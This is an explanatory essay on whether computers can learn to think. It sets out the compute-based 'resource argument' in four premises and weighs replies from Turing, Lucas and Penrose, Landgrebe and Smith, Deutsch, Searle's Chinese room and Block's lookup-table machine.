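# Whether a computer can learn to think: the argument from computing resources and the replies to it

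## The question and the argument in four premises

Whether a computer can learn to think is an old question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI). It is now also a practical one, because companies and governments make plans that depend on when AI systems will do the work of skilled people, software engineers among the first. According to the resource argument, a general learning method with enough calculation and data will sooner or later produce a program that can do whatever human thinkers do. On this view, machine thinking depends on the quantity of resources, not on a missing ingredient. Some opponents think that computers lack something thought requires, while others think that a suitable program exists in principle but that nobody could find it or pay for it.

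*Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) calls this view the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" and, before that, to a 1976 essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec thought the computers of the day were more than a million times too slow to match even the optic nerve. Albanie, who now designs tests for AI systems, came to the view after spending months on specialised designs for computer vision and then seeing a simple system, trained with far more computation, beat them in early 2021. Such experiences explain why many engineers find the argument persuasive, but they do not establish that what held for recognising pictures holds for everything people do by thinking.

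### Programs, compute and trained networks

A program is a list of instructions that a machine follows. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that opened the modern debate, compared the machine to a clerk who calculates on paper from a book of rules and may not depart from them. In a computer, a store of numbers replaces both the paper and the book. The instruction "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back" might become the ten digits 6809430217. Other instructions send the machine back to an earlier step until some condition holds, so a short program can produce a very long calculation. Because the instructions are also numbers in the store, one program can write or alter another.

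Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building or running a program. Engineers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication; FLOP per second measures speed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, the largest efforts to build an AI model had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025. A person who did one step every second would need some 200 million times the age of the universe for that. A hundred thousand chips, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would need about twelve days if they never had to wait for data. (They do, and real runs take weeks or months.)

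For much of the history of AI, people wrote the rules by hand. In *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, Jiang (2026) contrasts hand-written grammar, which is predictable but fails on the many exceptions in real language, with systems that extract patterns from a large amount of text. Today's leading systems are of the second kind and use neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. Programmers write the code that does the multiplying and adding, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights, and the system's behaviour depends on them. So when supporters of the resource argument talk of "finding a program", they mostly mean finding weights.

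A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. In Jiang's example, "The cat sat on the" yields 0.41 for "mat", 0.19 for "floor" and 0.11 for "sofa". Training software compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next, then adjusts every weight slightly to make that word more likely. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word. In this example, the loss is 0.89 if the next word is "mat" and 2.21 if it is "sofa". Developers repeat this step over trillions of pieces of text, and the average loss at the end of this first stage of training is the pretraining loss.

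Jiang's students use the same procedure to train a toy network with 10,688 weights on 28 lines of text. Over 300 steps the loss per character falls from 3.51 to 0.35, which means the probability the network gives the right character rises from about 3% to about 71%. It has presumably done little more than memorise the 28 lines. Jiang points out that the same loop trains a real language model, and that only the data, the model and the scale are radically different. The resource argument depends on how much that difference in scale can achieve.

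After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well. Running the finished model, with its weights fixed, is called inference. Inference also uses a growing amount of compute, because many recent models produce intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To use a model for work, engineers wrap it in more code, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness runs the model repeatedly, passes its output to tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back in. AI systems that work on software for hours at a time combine a model with a harness.

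### Three senses of "think"

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "think", which can be used in three senses. In the performance sense, a machine thinks if it carries out tasks that require thought from people, such as proving a theorem or finding a bug in a program. In the process sense, it thinks only if it gets its results the way people do. In the experience sense, it thinks only if it is aware of something or feels something while it works.

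A machine can satisfy one of these senses without satisfying the others. A pocket calculator does long division, but not the way a schoolchild does, and hardly anyone supposes that it feels anything. Turing allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, had the experience sense in mind in 1949, when he declined to equate machine and brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man gives correct answers in Chinese by following rules but doesn't understand the answers, raises a related doubt.

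Forecasts about AI and employment depend on performance alone. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The definition does not depend on how the AI works or whether it feels anything, so a belief about whether computers can have experiences does not commit anyone to an early or a late date. Someone who is certain that no computer will ever have an experience can consistently expect an Automated Coder within two years.

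Process does matter indirectly, because a system that reaches right answers by an unfamiliar route may fail where no competent person would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that models' accuracy on mathematics problems can drop significantly when someone adds irrelevant information to the question. But a weakness like that shows up in performance, so a forecaster can count it as a failure without first deciding what thinking is.

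### Turing's question and his estimate

Turing took much the same course. He considered "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. Any digital computer can imitate any other if it has enough storage and time, so Turing narrowed the question to whether one particular computer could play the game well if given adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate program. Engineers can buy or build storage and speed, but the program must be produced separately, and Turing went on to estimate how much work that would take.

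Turing began with storage. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end, guessed that most of it was used for visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the game took more than 10⁹, about half of his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer he worked with held around 174,000, nearly 6,000 times less than 10⁹, though he thought 10⁷ was practicable with the techniques of the day. He was even less worried about speed, because electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. On this basis he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Misleading three questioners in ten for five minutes is a modest standard, far below what holding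 a job requires.

With the hardware more or less available, the remaining task was to write the program. Turing reckoned that he produced about 1,000 digits of program a day, or a hundred ten-digit instructions. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years (18,250 days) would produce 1.095 × 10⁹ digits, enough to fill the store he had assumed. (He did not say whether his daily digits were binary or decimal, but this changes the result only by a factor of about three.) The estimate assumes no holidays and, as Turing noted, no discarded work. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

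Three thousand working years is a feasible amount of labour, since large software firms use more than that every year. The greater difficulty is that the sixty people would have to know what to write. Nobody could have told them in 1950 or could tell them today, because people cannot state the rules by which they understand a sentence or notice that a plan will fail.

Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, rather than writing an adult mind directly. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program people had to write would be short. The first attempt would not succeed, so an experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again.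 This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness does not have to wait for a chance mutation to fix it.

He proposed teaching the machine with rewards and punishments, signals that make it more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. He recognized that the number of these signals limits how much a pupil can learn from them alone, so the teacher also needs some kind of language for giving instructions. He expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil.

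Turing's plan closely resembles present practice. Reinforcement learning uses reward, pretraining on text supplies information in bulk, and developers cannot tell from a model's weights why it does what it does. Turing's estimate of the education required was far too low, however. He assumed it would take about as much work as educating a human child, but language models train on trillions of pieces of text, more than any child could hear or read. He also left open how much the designers should build in, and mentioned a complete system of logical inference as one possibility. He did not claim to have shown that the plan would work, and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He had taught a child machine a few things, but by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He contributed the outline of an argument in which adequate hardware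 will come with time and learning replaces the work of the sixty programmers.

### The four premises

In its present form the resource argument has four premises.

1. The computability premise: whatever people do by thinking, some computer program could do. The skeptic who rejects it holds that human thought includes something no calculation can reproduce.
2. The affordability premise: such a program needs no more compute than people can build and pay for. Its critics suspect that the brain does far more calculation than it seems to, or that money, chips or electricity will run short.
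3. The learnability premise: a general training method can find such a program without a theory of how thinking works. Against it stand those who believe that evolution built too much structure into the brain for training to rediscover.
4. The current-methods premise: the methods now in use, with ordinary improvements, are of that kind. The doubters here are often AI researchers themselves, who expect thinking machines one day but by a method nobody has yet invented.

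People often accept the computability premise because they compare the brain to a computer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told an audience at the University of Toronto that "the brain is a biological computer" and asked why a digital one could not do the same things, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. Even if the analogy is sound, it doesn't show what computing resources a thinking program would need, or whether anyone can find that program.

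Suppose, however, that all four premises are true. Software engineering is thinking work that people do at a keyboard, so a program that can do it exists, people can afford to run it, and methods already in use will find it once they have enough resources. (The learnability premise has to limit the compute required, because a search that needed more than the world could ever build would find nothing in practice.) Only the resources are still missing, so their growth determines when the program will be found.

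Forecasters often work with effective compute, which is compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. A method that gets the same performance from half the calculation doubles effective compute. If the task needs *N* units of effective compute, developers now have *A*, and the supply grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is log(*N*/*A*) / log(*g*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models has recently grown about 5 times a year, and that better methods multiply effective compute by roughly another 2 to 6 times a year. Multiplying the two rates puts *g* roughly between 10 and 30.

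Suppose, for illustration, that human-level software engineering needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's models. The wait is three years at tenfold annual growth and two at thirtyfold. If the requirement is a million times, the wait is six years or about four. A thousandfold mistake about the requirement thus moves the date by only two or three years, so supporters of the argument can be fairly relaxed about not knowing it. But this depends on fast growth, and if effective compute only doubles each year, the same mistake moves the date by ten years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and expected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It also warned that investors disappointed by the returns could sharply cut their spending.

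The AI Futures Project reasons along these lines. Its forecasters use trends in what AI systems can do to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, then work out when growth will supply it. Their dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They also concede in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that treating training compute as one number that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught".

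How the calculation changes when someone rejects a premise depends on the premise. Rejecting computability leaves no date to forecast, while rejecting affordability moves the date later, perhaps forever. A fairly common position accepts both of these premises but rejects learnability and the current-methods premise. People who hold it think that the brain is a machine and that a computer of reasonable size could match it, but that nobody will get there by training ever larger networks on ever more data. On their view, the date depends on when someone works out how thinking is put together, which a forecaster cannot predict from the growth rate of compute. Those who reject only the current-methods premise are waiting for a better training method, which might arrive next year or in forty years and might need less compute than developers already own.

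## Whether a program could do everything a human thinker does

The computability premise claims only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone can write it, find it by training or afford to run it. Its defenders usually argue that the brain is a physical object and that a computer can imitate any physical object. They cite a mathematical result that Turing proved in 1936 for the second claim, but that result is narrower than the claim, so they also need an assumption about physics.

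### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

In his 1936 paper, Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every formula in a standard logical language, whether the formula has a proof. To show this, he needed an exact account of what a mechanical procedure is. Logicians call such a procedure an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method as a finite number of exact instructions that give a result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry them out with only paper and pencil, and would need no insight or ingenuity. Long division is an effective method.

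A Turing machine is an idealised device for carrying out such methods. It reads a tape one square at a time, and each square is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. For each combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol it is reading, a finite table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. Turing based these restrictions on the limits of a human clerk, who can tell apart only so many symbols, take in only so many squares at a glance and be in only so many states of mind. The tape is less realistic because it never runs out.

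Turing proved that one Turing machine can do the work of all the others. This universal machine reads a description of another machine's table of rules from its own tape and carries out the steps that machine would have taken. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary computer is universal in this sense, which is why one laptop can both play chess and run a payroll.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim. Because "effective" is an informal notion, Turing thought that every argument for the thesis ultimately rested on intuition, although Saul Kripke and several other logicians have since argued that it can be proved. Either way, the evidence for it is strong. A Turing machine can perform every effective calculation that logicians have examined. Logicians have also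 defined effective calculation in more than half a dozen ways that look very different, and all the definitions pick out the same functions.

The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a clerk can do by rote. It leaves open what machines in general and brains can do, since either might contain some process that no clerk could follow. The argument from the brain needs a stronger claim, put forward by the physicist David Deutsch in 1985, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Writers often call this the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the name because neither Turing nor Church proposed it, and finds similar confusions in the work of Daniel Dennett, John Searle and other well-known philosophers.

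The stronger claim could be false, because some well-defined tasks are beyond every Turing machine. One can number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many functions on the whole numbers to list this way, so most functions have no program. One example is the halting function, whose value for *n* is 1 if the *n*th Turing machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Logicians have imagined a device that could compute it by taking one second over its first step, half a second over the next, a quarter over the one after and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two seconds. It writes down a 0, simulates the *n*th machine, and changes the 0 to a 1 if that machine stops, so after two seconds the digit is correct. Nobody knows how to build such a device, but nobody has shown that it is physically impossible, and the encyclopedia treats its possibility as an open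 empirical question.

### From the brain to a program

The argument from the brain has five steps.

1. Whatever people do by thinking, their brains do, together with their senses and the rest of their bodies. This is an assumption, and a dualist, who holds that the mind is something over and above matter, rejects it.
2. The brain is a finite physical system that obeys the same laws as other matter. This is an empirical claim with a great deal of support.
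3. A Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system as precisely as the purpose requires. This is the physical thesis in a slightly weaker form, and it is also an empirical claim.
4. A universal machine can do whatever that Turing machine does. This is Turing's theorem.
5. A simulation that gives the answers the brain would have given has done the same work. In the performance sense of "think", this is true by definition. A simulated storm leaves everyone dry, but a simulated calculation of a tax bill produces the tax bill.

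It follows that some program can do whatever people do by thinking. The step most open to challenge is the claim that a computer can simulate the brain. Deutsch considers that claim as good as proved. In his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks" (abridged version published by the Oxford Martin School, 2012), he holds that it follows from the known laws of physics, because they imply that some program, given enough time and memory, can emulate anything a physical object does. But this deduction is only as secure as those laws, and physicists know that they are incomplete, so it cannot refute a critic who expects the missing physics to matter for thought.

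Some people see no need to appeal to universality. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog commentary on Deutsch's essay, suggests that if the brain can think, it is natural to suppose that a machine could. That is a good reason to believe in a thinking machine of some sort, but the machine might have to contain whatever special process the brain contains, and then a program on an ordinary computer would not be enough.

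Noise in the brain gives better support to the claim that a program could simulate it. One imaginary device can compute things a Turing machine can't because it stores an uncomputable number, with all its infinitely many digits, on a single square of tape. A brain could use such a number only if it could distinguish between quantities that first differ at the thousandth decimal place, and random fluctuations in warm, wet nerve tissue swamp far larger differences. If a person's answers don't depend on the digits lost in the noise, a simulation can round them off and think just as well. This doesn't rule out uncomputable physics in the brain, but it is hard to see how thinking could use it.

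### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known attempt to prove that no program can match the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed his own versions in books of 1989 and 1994. Both relied on a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its denial. For any consistent system *S* that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "*S* cannot prove this sentence". If *S* could prove *G*, it could also prove that this proof exists. That would amount to proving *G* false, so *S* would contradict itself. A consistent *S* therefore cannot prove *G*, which is what *G* states, so *G* is true.

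The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes how Lucas gets from this to a conclusion about minds:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has a fixed stock of initial assumptions and operations, so the statements it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can never produce as a truth.
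3. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something the machine cannot, and so is not that machine.

A defender of the machine might add the missing sentence as a new axiom, but that creates a different system with its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat his argument. *The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas, 2003) presents this as a dialogue. A "mechanist" proposes a machine as a model of Lucas's mind, and Lucas asks whether it can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and could also prove that 2 and 2 make 5. If it cannot, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Lucas then knows that the sentence is true, so the machine is not a model of him. He accepted that people might one day make something out of silicon with a mind of its own, but he denied that a Turing machine could adequately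 represent a mind.

Penrose's 1994 version starts with a mathematician who supposes that a formal system *F* captures all her reasoning. She knows her reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood, so *F* must be sound too. So must *F*′, which is *F* plus the supposition that she is *F*. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true. But *F*′ cannot prove that sentence, even though, on her supposition, it captures everything she can work out. This is a contradiction, and since *F* could have been any formal system, Penrose concluded that none captures her reasoning. He believes that the brain does the thinking, so he also concluded that physics must contain something uncomputable. He looked for it in quantum processes inside microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes in cells.

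Critics have mostly attacked the claim that the mathematician can see that *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* *S* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *S* can prove this conditional itself. To assert *G* outright, the mathematician has to know that *S* is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection when Lucas first put the argument to him. Lucas answered that people can judge a system from outside, as Gerhard Gentzen did when he proved ordinary arithmetic consistent using principles that go beyond it. But those wider principles might be inconsistent too. Gottlob Frege trusted his set theory until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. And if *S* captures everything a person can reason out, that person cannot judge it from outside.

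Lucas also argued that people cannot be inconsistent machines, because such a machine would assert anything, whereas people drop a contradiction once they notice it. He wrote that people's inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", but the same could be true of a program's. Gödel's theorem applies to a system that asserts only what follows from its axioms and never takes anything back. A program that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them can assert its own Gödel sentence without having proved it. The rules by which the computer runs that program may be consistent, but they imply only that the program will print a certain sentence, not that the sentence is true.

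Mathematicians seem to work in this fallible way. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a flaw in it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott cited this case against Penrose, who replied that only conclusions mathematicians regard as "unassailable" should count. McDermott thought that notion was too vague to help. The philosopher David Chalmers thought Penrose's 1994 argument was most vulnerable where the mathematician claims to know that she is sound. He tried to show that this claim leads to a contradiction even without assuming that she is a machine.

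Paul Benacerraf replied to Lucas that the system behind a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could ever construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that he could call on all the world's mathematicians, and on computers. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, yet nobody concludes that Lucas has a different kind of mind.

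Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that the mind is more than a machine. Gödel himself concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. According to Lucas, Gödel was a convinced dualist who believed the first alternative, but he needed more than the theorem to reach it. Without the Gödel argument, Penrose's physics has little to support it. The brain is probably too warm for delicate quantum effects to influence how nerve cells fire, and no known physical process would let engineers build a device more powerful than a Turing machine.

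In 2026 AI systems proved several conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which weakens the practical claim that programs lack mathematical insight. These proofs don't affect the logic of the Gödel argument, because a proof that a computer can check is a derivation inside a formal system, and Lucas never denied that machines could produce such derivations.

### Minds as complex systems

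Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without Gödel in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. As Rapaport (2023) reconstructs their case in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts its behavior. They argue that no such model is possible for any complex system, including the brain and even turbulence in a fluid, which they count among the simplest examples. In their view, averages over time and space lose essential information about a complex system, its behavior depends on a long history rather than just the last step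 or two, and even an approximate model becomes inaccurate exponentially fast.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, replies that functional equivalence is enough. He distinguishes emulating someone, which means going through the same internal steps, from simulating someone, which means getting the same results by any steps. AGI requires only simulation. The program doesn't have to match any particular person, because human abilities vary and it only has to fall within their range. For example, no model can predict the weather in London on a given day next year, but a good one can generate a year of weather that a meteorologist would find normal. Similarly, a program that could never predict what a certain engineer will type next Tuesday might still write code as well as she does.

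Landgrebe and Smith say they mean mathematical impossibility, like that of computing the halting function, but Rapaport points out that they give no mathematical proof. They argue that no *known* type of model can capture complex systems, then rule out new types largely on the authority of famous physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. They also demand a perfection that people do not achieve. For example, they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. The sensible comparison is with human drivers, who get through a complex world with incomplete models of it and sometimes crash.

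These replies seem sufficient against the claim of impossibility. Complexity also does not imply uncomputability, since a computer can produce chaotic behaviour by working through simple equations step by step. Landgrebe and Smith have a better point about learning. They argue that conversation has no fixed statistical pattern to sample from, so no set of training examples could be adequate. They also claimed that nobody could begin to collect the data for a network that responds appropriately to a conversation as a whole, which now looks wrong. Rapaport already thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably responded in this way, although he denied that it understood what it said.

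### Deutsch's combination of views

Deutsch is as confident of the computability premise as anyone, but he denies that more computation brings a thinking program nearer. In the 2012 essay he argued that AGI must be possible but that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades because its obstacle was philosophical. In his view, people are distinctive because they create new explanations, which they do by conjecture and criticism, as the philosopher Karl Popper described. Nobody knows how to turn that into a program. In a line from the full essay, quoted in the blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014), Deutsch compares building an AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly once they are tall enough.

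A chess program has a fixed goal, and Deutsch (2019) says in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that programmers have made every improvement since Turing's first design by confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to reach it. A thinker can change the goal, invent a new game or refuse to play. Nobody can state in advance what would count as success for a program that could do this, so Deutsch concludes that developers will have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

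Readers on the forum LessWrong tested this reasoning in a discussion called *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. One of Deutsch's examples was a program that explains dark matter. If the programmers have to list the acceptable explanations beforehand, they have already done the creative work. One reader objected that they need no such list, because a program could generate hypotheses at random and check each against the observations. Another replied that testing every possible hypothesis is unworkable and that the hard part is reaching good ones quickly. Both accepted that a suitable program exists but disagreed about how anyone could find it in a reasonable time.

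Deutsch's own account of human origins counts against his view of training. He argues that evolution selected our ancestors for the ability to copy their elders' complex behaviour, not for innovation, which hardly happened for hundreds of thousands of years. In his account, creativity came with this ability because copying such behaviour requires guessing what it is for. If so, a process that rewarded one thing produced a much more general ability, and training might do the same. This does not show whether training could do so with feasible resources. Deutsch thinks a single idea may be all that is missing, since humans have the general ability and apes lack it, although their DNA differs so little. The LessWrong readers also objected that the human addition may be small yet useless without everything apes already have.

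### A program nobody could build

For work done at a keyboard, the computability premise can be established without physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, D. Boyer observed in 1983 that any person's lifetime output is finite, so a machine could contain all of it. Lucas objected that the issue is what a person could do, not just what the person happens to do. A table that paired every possible message of 1,000 characters with a competent person's reply would meet that objection. If there are 100 different characters to choose from, the table would have 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, entries. That number is finite, and a Turing machine can look up an entry in any finite table, whatever brains are made of. A similar but far larger table would cover every exchange that could fit into a career. Lucas's argument does not apply to it, because he was discussing an idealised mind that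 never dies.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could store even the smaller table, and nobody could fill it in without already having the answers. If Penrose is right about physics, every program that matches a person might be too large to store, as the table is. If the argument from the brain is sound, there is also a program no larger than a detailed simulation of one brain, but the argument doesn't show how much compute that program would need or how to find one that needs less.

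## Whether the right behaviour amounts to thinking

A table that paired every possible message with a good reply would converse as well as a person, but hardly anyone would say that it thinks. This suggests that someone could accept the whole computability premise and still object that a program might give all the right answers without thinking, because handling symbols is not thinking, however much of it a computer does.

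### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known version of the objection. Searle's target was "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. His main example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a program of this kind could answer that he didn't, because it had stored information about restaurants.

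Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He uses the rules to match symbols by their shapes alone and to choose which ones to hand out in response. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and his responses answers. Even if the rules were so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he would be doing everything a computer running the same program does, Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

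In a later statement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he reasons from three premises:

1. A program is purely formal. It specifies operations on symbols without regard to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Formal operations are not enough, by themselves, to produce contents.

It follows that running a program is not enough by itself for having a mind. The controversy is mostly about whether form alone can produce content, and the Chinese room thought experiment is meant to persuade people that it can't.

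Philosophers call this "aboutness" intentionality. Searle took it as an empirical fact that processes in the brain cause it, so he thought an artificial mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He accepted that machines could think, writing that "We are precisely such machines", and he allowed that other materials might work as well as nerve cells. But he saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to produce understanding than to expect a simulation of lactation to produce milk. A simulated tax calculation does produce a real tax bill, however, so the question is whether understanding is more like the milk or the bill. The answers in Chinese, at least, are like the bill, because the people outside the room receive real answers.

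### Three replies

According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. A defender might say that he now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also argued that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, the man's stomach would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

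The example of the man who memorises the rules is less decisive than it looks, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A laptop can run a simulated computer that has a virus although the laptop itself has none. So even if the man understands nothing, something in him might. The remark about squiggles counts against this only if the rules really are that simple, and rules that let him pass for a native speaker could hardly be.

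Supporters of the robot reply propose to supply the missing content by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, which would connect the symbols to the world. Searle noted that this concedes that thinking involves more than handling symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the legs. He knows none of this and just follows the rules. Supporters can respond that they meant the whole robot, not the man inside it, but then they depend on the systems reply.

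The brain-simulator reply, in which the program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker, is closest to the argument from physics for the computability premise. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous network of water pipes, one connection for each synapse, until the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, he argued, because the simulation copies only the formal pattern of the firings and leaves out their power to cause mental states. But the simulated speaker would say everything the real one says, including that she understands Chinese, so the missing power would not affect anything a speaker says. Searle left it to brain research to identify this power.

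He also admitted that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, until someone found out that a formal program explained its behaviour. On his view, behaviour is good evidence of a mind, but knowledge of how the robot works can override it.

### A machine that looks up its replies

A year later the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described inner workings that almost everyone agrees would override it. He was attacking a behaviourist definition of intelligence, a word he used to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. A test that relies on a human judge, such as Turing's, is weak because the judge may be easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist, answered any remark containing "father" with a stock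 question about fathers, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore considered a stricter definition, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block's machine meets even that standard. A huge team of programmers considers every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, and keeps those in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When the questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. When the questioner types C, it looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can keep this up for the whole hour. Yet Block said it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies is the programmers' own. He compared it to a man who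 seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves to the other.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He claimed only that some processes, such as retrieving stored replies, are too simple to count. He did not require the process to resemble the human one, so Martians who reasoned by quite different methods could be fully intelligent.

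McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions even the view that a lookup table can't think. If scientists had a working computer model of a mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table, much as programmers often save time by storing results instead of recalculating them. If the original model thinks, he argues, one can't dismiss out of hand the idea that the converted version does too. A critic might answer that any thinking happened while the procedure was filling the table, and that the table merely records it.

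### How large the table would be

A table for 1,000-character messages needs 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries if there are 100 possible characters. With only 30 characters, enough for the 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks, it still needs 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. Even for 55-character messages, a table using this smaller alphabet would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰.

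Most of those exchanges are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help much. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) uses an estimate of roughly one bit per character for English, which gives about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, exchanges that would look like English. Block estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, assuming 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each. McDermott, who allowed longer messages and 50 exchanges, arrived at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries.

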